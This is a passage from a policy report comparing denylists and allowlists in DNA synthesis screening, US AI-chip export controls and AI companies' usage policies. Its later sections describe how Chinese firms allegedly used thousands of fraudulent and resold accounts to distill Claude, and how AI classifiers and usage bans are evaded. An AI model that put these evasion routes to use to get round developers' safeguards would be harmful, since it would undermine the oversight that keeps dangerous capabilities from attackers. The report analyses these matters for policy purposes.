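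Stricter checks would also turn away more honest customers. Suppliers told IBBIS that genuine university researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa commonly use personal email addresses, which might look suspicious. On an early form, IBBIS asked established institutions for formal approval of the work, but it stopped after learning that some highly reputable laboratories have no such procedure. Start-ups and community laboratories can have similar trouble proving that they are legitimate. Customers' own explanations are often little help, because many write only "research purposes".

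Carter and colleagues favour an approval that scientists could obtain once and show to any supplier. This seems the most promising way to check everyone without delaying every order, provided that people outside large universities can get it. But a stolen or fraudulent approval would be more valuable, because it would work at many suppliers.

### Who has to screen

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reviews national and EU measures, none of which yet obliges every supplier to screen. The UK's 2024 guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed a mandate in December 2025, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global annual revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. A New Zealand bill would also require screening but has stalled over its provisions on genetic modification. China has no national policy, though large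 Chinese manufacturers such as BGI have joined the IGSC and attest that they follow its standards.

The United States issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and tied screening to federal research money in 2024. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the 2024 framework was to cover sequences of at least 200 letters at first, and at least 50 from October 2026. The May 2025 executive order that paused gain-of-function research also required officials to revise or replace the 2024 framework within 90 days.

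The replacement arrived 15 months late, on 5 November 2026, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out its main terms:

- Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
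- Suppliers must put every order of 50 letters or more through screening software that NIST has verified. They must also check who their customers are, tell the authorities about flagged orders and store their records for eight years or more.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years.

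The policy adds an allowlist of approved suppliers, which HHS and the Department of Agriculture will publish, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions. It also makes NIST responsible for maintaining the denylist of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. NIST will test suppliers and screening tools with simulated attacks, which should be better than letting each supplier vouch for itself. However, a sequence NIST overlooks could get past every supplier that does only the minimum screening.

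The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting. But Endy said NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it. Gronvall objected that the policy covers only newly made benchtop machines, not the many already in laboratories, and that people can alter DNA without ordering it.

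The policy's largest gap is research without federal funding, which makes up an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens. Laboratories doing this work don't have to follow the policy, and neither do suppliers that serve only private customers. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes the policy will lead companies to screen all customers. Some probably will, because running separate systems for federally funded and private customers is awkward, but a company with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening.

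Only Congress can close this gap fully. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, which would require private companies to screen orders. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027.

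The industry largely supports mandatory screening. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Suppliers that screen currently compete with others that save money by not screening. Mehta and Hopkins caution that a badly designed law could protect large suppliers from competition, because they can afford compliance more easily than small ones. They suggest public NIST standards and a bigger market in outside screening services, so that small companies don't have to build their own systems.

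## Export licences for AI chips

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the US president to regulate exports, mainly through the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and issues the licences. Since October 2022, BIS has used this power to limit China's access to the chips that companies need in large numbers to train and run advanced AI models. This is a blunt way to govern dangerous capabilities, because the same chips can run a hacking tool or a cancer research model. But only a few companies design and make the chips, so officials can restrict sales without judging what each model can do.

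### How the checks work

An exporter of AI chips goes through several checks, roughly in this order.

1. The exporter looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, which defines controlled chips by technical thresholds. The main measure is "total processing performance", roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The list covers chips that score 4,800 or more, and some slower ones.
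2. The exporter checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and some of the strictest rules apply to group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.
3. The exporter checks whether the buyer is on the Entity List. Selling to a listed company can require a licence even for goods that its neighbours can buy freely.
4. The exporter considers what the buyer will do with the chips, because BIS requires a licence for certain uses wherever they take place.
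5. If any check calls for a licence, the exporter applies and officials decide. Under a "presumption of denial" they will nearly always refuse. Under "case-by-case review" they weigh the details.

The lists of items, countries, buyers and uses all work as denylists, since an unlisted chip can go to an unlisted buyer in an unlisted country without a licence. The Validated End User programme adds an allowlist of companies that BIS has approved in advance. Suppliers can send these companies specified items without applying for a licence each time.

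### The committee that edits the lists

BIS (2008) describes the Entity List as public notice of parties that can trigger restrictions when they are recipients. The interagency End-User Review Committee decides who is on the list. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee has members from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and from the Treasury where appropriate. Any member can propose a change, and the committee must vote within 30 days unless all members agree to wait.

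The committee adds a name by majority vote, but must vote unanimously to remove a name or modify its entry. Admitting a company as a Validated End User requires a unanimous vote, but removing one requires only a majority, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*.

| List | Vote to add a company | Vote to remove a company |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List (denylist) | Majority | Unanimous |
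| Validated End Users (allowlist) | Unanimous | Majority |

Both rules make it easier to refuse a buyer than to permit one, because at this level a single department can keep a company on the denylist or off the allowlist. A department that loses a vote can appeal to a higher committee, then to a review board and finally to the president. The higher bodies do not need unanimity.

A listed company has fewer options. It can ask for removal, a right that BIS wrote into the regulations in 2008, but the same committee that listed it decides the request, and the company cannot appeal the decision through the regulations' ordinary procedure. BIS estimates that a request takes 15 hours to prepare, so the paperwork is not the main obstacle. The committee also reviews the whole list every year and can correct mistakes that nobody has complained about.

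### The AI Diffusion Rule

Before 2025, the chip controls applied mainly to China and to other countries that worried US officials. In January 2025, in its final days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which started from a worldwide licence requirement and then listed who could avoid it. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out its main terms:

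- Buyers in 18 allied and partner countries faced no restrictions.
- Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and did not count towards any national cap.
- Companies based in close allies and partners could apply to become "Universal Verified End Users" if they met security standards. They could then place up to 7% of their global AI computing capacity in countries around the world.
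- Companies based elsewhere, outside the countries of concern, could apply for a national version of this status and buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years.
- Other buyers outside the close allies shared a cap of 50,000 chips per country. Governments that signed a security agreement with the United States could double it.

The rule was the most ambitious allowlist anyone had tried to apply to AI. It named 18 favoured countries and set criteria that companies elsewhere could try to meet, so an Indian data-centre operator with good security did not have to wait for India to join the list. By default, it rationed chips to other countries, but it refused them to China and other countries of concern. It also controlled exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models, but not of open-weight ones. The government restricted AI models again with an export order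 in June 2026.

The exemption for small orders would have spared most universities and hospitals a licence application, but it was also an obvious way to evade the controls. A smuggler with several shell companies could have placed several orders of 1,700 chips, each worth around $50 million at about $30,000 a chip.

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with its main provisions. Commerce told its staff not to enforce the rule and called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes protests from industry and allied governments. Poland, Switzerland and Israel were among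 the friendly countries left out of the 18. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had warned in February 2025 that countries facing caps would look elsewhere for AI infrastructure, and that China would benefit.

Supporters of the rule could answer that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to supply their own market and had little to offer Poland. But a cap can damage relations with an ally even if the ally never reaches it. A denylist of countries avoids this problem because it does not name friendly countries. Since Commerce never enforced the rule, nobody knows whether approved operators would have kept their chips from those the rule was meant to exclude.

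Officials stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule long before they replaced it, so it stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. They sent a final rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, GAO concluded that the press release announcing non-enforcement was legally a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, 18 months after abandoning it.

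### The rules in late 2026

Now that the Diffusion Rule is gone, chip sales again depend on denylists of countries and buyers, which have grown. The November rule restores earlier licence requirements for three country groups, including D:5. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass chips on. In these five countries, buyers that are headquartered in the US or have a US parent are exempt if they qualify and the exporter reports the sale. Swiss and Polish buyers, whose purchases were capped under the Diffusion Rule, now generally need no licence unless their ownership or customers bring them under another provision.

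One of those provisions requires a licence for advanced chips supplied to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever they operate. The requirement dates from November 2023 (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026), but the unclear status of the Diffusion Rule had left exporters unsure whether it still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

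For buyers inside China, the policy became looser. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence for any chip as powerful as the H200. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for exports from the United States of chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read and write its memory. The exporter has to meet several conditions:

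- American customers must not have to wait longer for chips as a result.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau must stay within 50% of the volume sold for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must check its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur. This is hard to defend if the purpose is to limit Chinese companies' computing power, though it makes more sense if BIS worries about resale through countries where it cannot easily track the chips.

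### Chips designed to fit under the limit

When a rule uses technical thresholds, chip designers can work out exactly which chips will fall outside it. The first AI chip controls, in October 2022, applied to chips that were both fast at calculation and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with the data rate cut to 400 gigabytes per second and the calculating speed unchanged. The H800, a similar variant of the newer H100, followed in 2023.

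BIS removed the data-rate condition in October 2023, which brought both chips under control. Nvidia then designed the H20, which complied with the new rule. It scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which one of the rule's lower tiers began. The H20 was far slower at calculation than the H100, but it was still very useful for AI because it had more memory bandwidth, which matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for users.

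In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chip companies against redesigning products to get around a cut-off. "I'm going to control it the very next day," she said. It was 16 months later, in April 2025, that the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold stock and commitments. By July the government had changed its mind and said it would grant licences.

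The gap for cloud computing was much older. In January 2009, BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in another country. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in D:5 countries or Macau. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s.

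| What escaped the controls | When it began | When the government acted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800, with a reduced data rate | November 2022 | October 2023 | About 11 months |
| H20, with a reduced calculating speed | November 2023 | April 2025 | About 17 months |
| Renting controlled chips abroad | October 2022 | November 2026 | About four years |

The times for the two chips are counted from the first reports of each. A year is a long time in AI, and Chinese companies could keep the chips they had bought in the meantime. Nvidia did nothing wrong by obeying the rule as written, and some officials may have preferred that China buy weaker American chips instead of developing its own. But if the thresholds were meant to keep a given level of computing power out of China, they failed for much of the time between 2022 and 2025.

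The January 2026 rule responds sensibly to this problem. Only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared can qualify for case-by-case review, so Nvidia cannot get around the limit by designing a new chip that scores 20,999. The rule also counts memory bandwidth, which the main measure does not include. In effect, the rule replaces an open-ended technical category with a closed list of existing products, and a better chip will need a new decision from officials.

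The remote-access rule sets a new threshold, which adds together the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning those networked to operate as a whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether they count as linked and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers. This is ordinary legal advice, but it suggests that companies may be able to stay below the threshold by splitting their computing across unlinked sites.

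### Subsidiaries, shell companies and smugglers

The Entity List names companies, and a listed company can easily set up another. The United States listed Inspur Group, a large Chinese maker of servers, in March 2023, but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. Until then, exporters had to judge whether a sale to a subsidiary was really a sale to its parent.

In September 2025, BIS tried to cover such companies automatically. Its Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions on listed companies to any firm in which they held at least a 50% stake, "directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate". If one listed company held 30% of a firm and another held 20%, the rule covered that firm. The Treasury already used the same test for financial sanctions. Cassidy Levy's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* (2025) describes the rule as a response to a loophole that let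 foreign companies get around the controls.

The rule moved much of the work from officials to exporters, who now had to investigate their customers' owners. An exporter that knew a buyer had a listed owner but could not determine the size of the stake now needed a licence (International Trade Insights, 2025), whereas such sales had previously been allowed by default. A half-owned firm could ask the committee to exclude it from its owner's listing. Listed owners could still avoid the rule by reducing their stake below 50% or hiding it behind someone else's name.

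The rule had been in force for about six weeks when the United States suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after President Trump met President Xi in South Korea. In return, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The US suspension covers companies in every country, not only those in China.

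Shortly before the year ended, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). China extended its own suspension of measures against certain American companies by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). As of early December 2026, the half-ownership rule therefore still exists but is not being applied. The suspension matters less for the most advanced chips, because the separate headquarters rule covers Chinese-owned firms whether or not their parents are listed. It matters more for the many less advanced goods that need a licence only if the buyer is listed.

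The exchange also shows that the president ultimately controls the list. Security officials from several departments vote on individual names, but the president can give up a rule affecting thousands of companies in a trade negotiation. Unusually, the November rule on remote access was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to BIS (2026).

None of these ownership rules stops someone who lies about the buyer. In a case that the US Justice Department announced in December 2025, a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using false paperwork to disguise the goods and their destination. More than $50 million of the money came from China. The list of controlled items already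 covered both models, which were well above the thresholds, but the scheme depended on nobody checking whether the paperwork was true.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Smuggling at the low end of that range would be a minor problem, but the high end could supply several of the world's largest data centres of that year. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US government restricted the H20. These figures don't show what share of the chips the controls stopped.

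Outsiders can find it hard to tell smuggling from remote access. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Federal prosecutors are separately examining whether firms linked to a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, smuggled Nvidia technology into China, according to YAC News' *Jensen Huang quits Nvidia as smuggling and espionage inquiries widen* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has not been charged. Under BIS's 2009 advice, renting out the chips was not in itself an export, but Morrison Foerster considers BIS's current claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements "contestable".

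Megaspeed was also on a private allowlist. According to YAC News, Nvidia gave it partner status for cloud services four days after a new owner with ties to Huang took over. Even if the allegations prove false, the timing raises a problem for any system of approved buyers, because a company may change owners soon after it passes vetting.

Enforcement also depends on foreign governments, and on the United States answering their requests for help. Singapore held Huang's passport for eight months and asked the United States for help with its inquiry into suspected chip sales, but received little, according to sources quoted in CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months* (2026).

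### Delays and withdrawn approvals

A licence system can block a legitimate buyer by leaving an application unanswered. In fiscal 2023 BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck and that the backlog was the longest in more than 30 years. Among them were Nvidia's applications to sell the H20, which the government had already said it would approve. These delays would not have appeared in government figures on refusals, because BIS had not refused the applications.

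The figures also omit companies that never apply. When BIS moved H200-class chips to case-by-case review, it expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval. This is small but rare official evidence that a presumption of denial deters companies that might have had a good case. Some of those extra applications would presumably deserve refusal, but under the earlier policy nobody looked at the companies' reasons.

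Large companies can sometimes get a mistake corrected quickly. In October 2025 the committee listed Chinese subsidiaries of Arrow Electronics, an American electronic parts distributor. BIS allowed Arrow to resume normal business ten days after the company took action, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025). A small Chinese laboratory without American lawyers would probably wait much longer.

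A company can also lose its place on the allowlist. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China, and Taiwan's TSMC makes other chips there. All three had Validated End User status, which let them bring in American manufacturing equipment without a licence for each shipment. In August 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would withdraw the Korean companies' status at the end of the year, and TSMC soon disclosed that its Nanjing factory would lose its status too. BIS called the arrangement a loophole that gave foreign manufacturers an advantage over American ones. It did not accuse the companies of misusing the equipment.

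BIS said it would license what the factories needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. It expected this to create 1,000 extra applications a year, ten times the increase it later predicted from its new policy on H200s. Around the turn of the year, the government gave the companies annual approvals instead and spared them most of that paperwork. However, the owners now have permission to equip a factory for only one year at a time, although it takes years to build and may run for decades.

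## Banned uses and banned users in AI companies' general rules

Chip controls mainly affect the companies that build and run AI models. Everyone else reaches a model through its developer's app or through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The developer decides who may connect and what they may ask for. Most developers now admit nearly everyone and publish a list of forbidden uses, but OpenAI began with an allowlist.

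### How GPT-3 opened to the public

In 2020 OpenAI offered outside developers access to GPT-3, a language model that could write essays and simple programs. Applicants filled in a form about their background and their reasons for wanting access, and only those OpenAI approved could use the model, according to Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*. Tens of thousands of people joined the waiting list, and OpenAI admitted them in batches. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* reported that by March 2021 developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 applications.

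OpenAI also reviewed applications before developers could launch them. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) mentions uses that it almost always approved, uses that it disallowed, and detailed requirements for deciding other uses case by case. The rules could be very specific. In February 2021, for example, OpenAI clarified that developers could not build tools for generating tweets or Instagram posts.

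OpenAI removed these checks over about a year. It ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021. In October 2022 it let developers launch without waiting for a decision, provided they followed its policies. Two weeks later, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It would instead look for violations through automated and manual monitoring.

OpenAI (2021) said that progress on safety had allowed it to drop the waiting list. Newer versions of the model followed instructions better, a free filter helped developers catch harmful text, and OpenAI could review applications and monitor for misuse. OpenAI also hoped that more developers would find more creative uses. That is a good argument for a denylist, because reviewers cannot approve a use in advance if nobody has thought of it yet.

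In exchange, OpenAI gave up the chance to stop a harmful product before anyone used it, since monitoring usually finds misuse only after it has begun. OpenAI also lost the information on the application form, which probably made it easier for a banned developer to return under another name.

The downside was probably small at the time, because GPT-3 could do little to help a skilled hacker or virologist. When OpenAI ended the waiting list, it published nine categories of forbidden content, including spam, hate and malware. None of them mentioned biological weapons. OpenAI banned all adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful material from acceptable material. A company with a weak classifier may therefore ban a whole category and accept that some harmless material will be blocked.

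### How a usage policy works

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of forbidden uses and enforce it in several ways. Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, and OpenAI's took effect on 20 November.

A model asked to write ransomware will usually refuse, because its developer trained it to. If it starts to comply, a classifier may block the answer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* tells users that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation". This is sensible, since most of the people a classifier blocks may be innocent, as in the invented example at the start of this report.

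Anthropic also looks for suspicious behaviour across many requests. If it suspects a violation, it may warn the user or slow down, limit, suspend or close the account. OpenAI warns that users who break its rules may lose access.

OpenAI says users can appeal if they think it has enforced its policy wrongly, and promises to "work to make things right". Anthropic's policy contains no such promise. An appeal helps most when a company has closed someone's account, because that person knows what happened and has a reason to complain, while someone whose request a model refuses is less likely to appeal.

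Both denylists contain allowlists. OpenAI grants some partners exceptions, but only for an approved use under agreed conditions. Customers also need OpenAI's approval to use its models for national security, intelligence or law enforcement, or to run a service that gives others direct access to the models. Anthropic lets security and life-science professionals apply for adjusted safeguards. It may also write different restrictions into contracts with government customers, though it still had a dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

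### Cyber and biological weapons

The two companies forbid much the same things but in different amounts of detail.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Computer attacks | One clause on damaging or breaking into another's system, including "malicious or abusive cyber activity" | Eight kinds of activity, six of which depend on whether the user has authorisation |
| Biological weapons | One clause on developing, obtaining or using weapons of any kind | Making or planning to use such weapons, and altering biological agents in ways that affect how dangerous they are |

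Anthropic explicitly permits security research if the user owns the system, has the owner's permission, or is working within a bug bounty programme, in which a company invites outsiders to report flaws. Authorisation is the right place to draw the line, because a professional tester and an attacker may use the same technique on the same software. But a model cannot tell from the conversation whether a hospital hired the person asking, so an attacker can lie, and an honest tester may have no way to prove that they were hired.

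The biological clause has no similar exemption. It covers work to "adjust or optimize" properties of an agent such as its virulence or transmissibility. These changes closely resemble the outcomes in the US government's 2026 pathogen policy. Read literally, the clause would include weakening a virus to make a vaccine. The heading above it is about weapons, so Anthropic presumably doesn't mean to forbid vaccine research, but a cautious scientist could reasonably wonder whether the clause forbids it.

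Neither company names particular pathogens or hacking tools in these clauses, so a new virus or kind of malware does not make the written list outdated. New threats are more of a problem for the classifiers that enforce the list, which have to recognise each threat when a user asks about it.

The companies can also revise their rules quickly. In August 2025 Anthropic added a section on attacking computers and networks, and the new rules took effect a month later. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) cites a year of rapid progress in AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI lists 14 revisions to its rules since February 2021. A company can move faster than a government partly because it doesn't have to consult the people it may refuse to serve.

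### Bans by country and owner

Lists of forbidden uses have always come with restrictions on users. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) noted that developers in countries such as Cuba, Iran and Russia still could not sign up after OpenAI ended the waiting list. The rule was technically an allowlist of "supported countries", but it worked much like a denylist because most developers could sign up without individual checks.

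Anthropic did not permit use of its services in China either, but companies there could still use them through subsidiaries in other countries. On 4 September 2025 it barred organisations controlled by companies from unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says this includes any firm more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

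Anthropic argued that governments such as China's can force companies to share data or help intelligence services, regardless of what their employees want. Subsidiaries could also use Claude to build military applications or improve their parents' AI models. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described the ban as the first public move by a major US AI firm to block customers because of foreign ownership, and reported that it could affect revenues in the hundreds of millions. Risking that much revenue suggests that Anthropic took the security argument seriously, though the ban also hinders its Chinese competitors.

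Later that month, the US government adopted a similar ownership test, the Affiliates Rule, for its Entity List. That rule applied to firms whose owners were on a list, whereas Anthropic's applies to firms whose owners come from an unsupported country, even if nobody suspects them of anything. A European carmaker with a Chinese parent would therefore lose access along with a military contractor's subsidiary. The government soon suspended its rule, but Anthropic was still refusing Chinese-owned subsidiaries in February 2026, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

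### Fraudulent and resold accounts

That February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of getting around its restrictions to copy Claude's abilities. They had allegedly used distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic said these three had distilled Claude without permission, in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One network of resellers controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

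In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people affiliated with Alibaba had conducted another 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (eWeek) puts the number of accounts slightly below 25,000, and *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) puts it slightly above.

The numbers were much larger by September. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese AI companies that month and gave totals for five.

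| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

We can't add the June and September figures for Alibaba, because the periods overlap. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. These counts and attributions come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models. The counts also leave out any copying Anthropic failed to detect.

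Anthropic says that when it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts used in the campaign, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another group. A ban on a user works only if the user can't easily return under another identity. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, and it can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country.

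Through the campaigns, Claude also served the kind of user that the ownership rule was supposed to exclude. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, apparently without telling the customers. One customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to have ties to the Chinese military, wanted an analysis of surveillance footage of a particular person. Others were building a case management system for a Chinese police force. These customers had not tried to evade Anthropic's ban and probably did not know they were using Claude.

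Distillation is difficult to stop with a list of dangerous requests because the individual requests can be harmless. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous cyber or biological capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. The distilled model also lacks Claude's safeguards. Both companies forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers without permission, but to enforce that rule they have to look for patterns across many requests.

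Anthropic saw no attempts to copy its Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 models, which only approved organisations can use. This is some evidence that an allowlist protects against copying, but not strong evidence, because Anthropic might have missed an attempt and the companies trying to copy its models had easier targets among the public ones. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable 5, which is open to everyone, but gave up when the safeguards interfered and turned to models with weaker safeguards.

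Most of the resellers' customers are not copying anything. Uren describes a grey market that serves professors, students, software developers and hobbyists in China, some of whom pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Many of them presumably want Claude for ordinary reasons, so the country ban wrongly refuses them if we judge people by their intentions. Resellers may also sell records of customers' conversations to AI companies.

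Uren expects this market to adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban, because it makes so much money. Uren sees more promise in penalties against particular Chinese companies, but the US government has been reluctant to impose them. In mid-June 2026 Reuters reported plans to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List. The government held back to avoid a confrontation with China.

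Attackers use resold access too. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency linked this rise to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." The agency did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers. This matters because the developer's classifiers may still check requests sent through a reseller, but they don't check requests to a downloaded model.

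Stricter identity checks would make resale harder, but honest customers would have to pass them too. In February Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. Students and new companies often have the least paperwork, and security researchers are among the people Anthropic most wants to help.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer can enforce its policy only while it runs the model. Some open-weight models come with a licence that forbids certain uses, such as Meta's licence for Llama 3, which prohibits using the model to create malware. But once someone has downloaded the model's parameters, Meta cannot see their requests or cut off their access, and they can retrain the model to refuse less. The licence may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it won't deter a ransomware gang. Other open-weight models come with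 a licence that forbids no particular uses, such as the MIT licence, a standard software licence under which DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

The restrictions on closed models therefore matter mainly for abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that attackers must wait 6-7 months for a downloadable model that matches the best closed models' cyber abilities.

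Distillation from Claude may speed up the development of open-weight models. If it does, each failure to keep out a banned user shortens the time during which the ban on dangerous uses is useful. But Anthropic's figures are counts of exchanges and don't measure how much distillation improved any model.

Supporters of restrictions can argue that six months is a valuable delay. If defenders get a new model first, they can use it to find and repair flaws in their own software, and distribute the repairs before attackers have an equally good tool. This only works if the company lets defenders use the model for this purpose during the delay. If the model refuses to look for flaws for anyone, defenders will be as unprepared as before when an equivalent open-weight model arrives.

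Critics can answer that the restrictions mainly burden honest people. A hospital's security team has to prove its identity or accept refusals, while a criminal can download a slightly older model without any identity check. The UK agency's findings support this view for ordinary attacks. It found that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were new, and a model from six months ago is probably good enough to exploit those. Attackers who switch to open models also avoid the developer's monitoring. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* warns that more sophisticated attackers may switch for this reason, so Anthropic's reports probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing.

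The critics are mostly right about abilities that open-weight models already have, but the supporters have a better case for restricting new ones. Companies should therefore remove restrictions as well as add them. If an open-weight model can already find a certain kind of software flaw, blocking requests to find it delays many defenders and stops only the attackers who don't bother to switch models.

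## Claude Fable 5, open to everyone with listed cyber uses blocked

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but only a small group of approved organisations that defend important software could use Claude Mythos 5. Classifiers intercept requests to Fable 5 about several dangerous subjects, and Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity classifiers.

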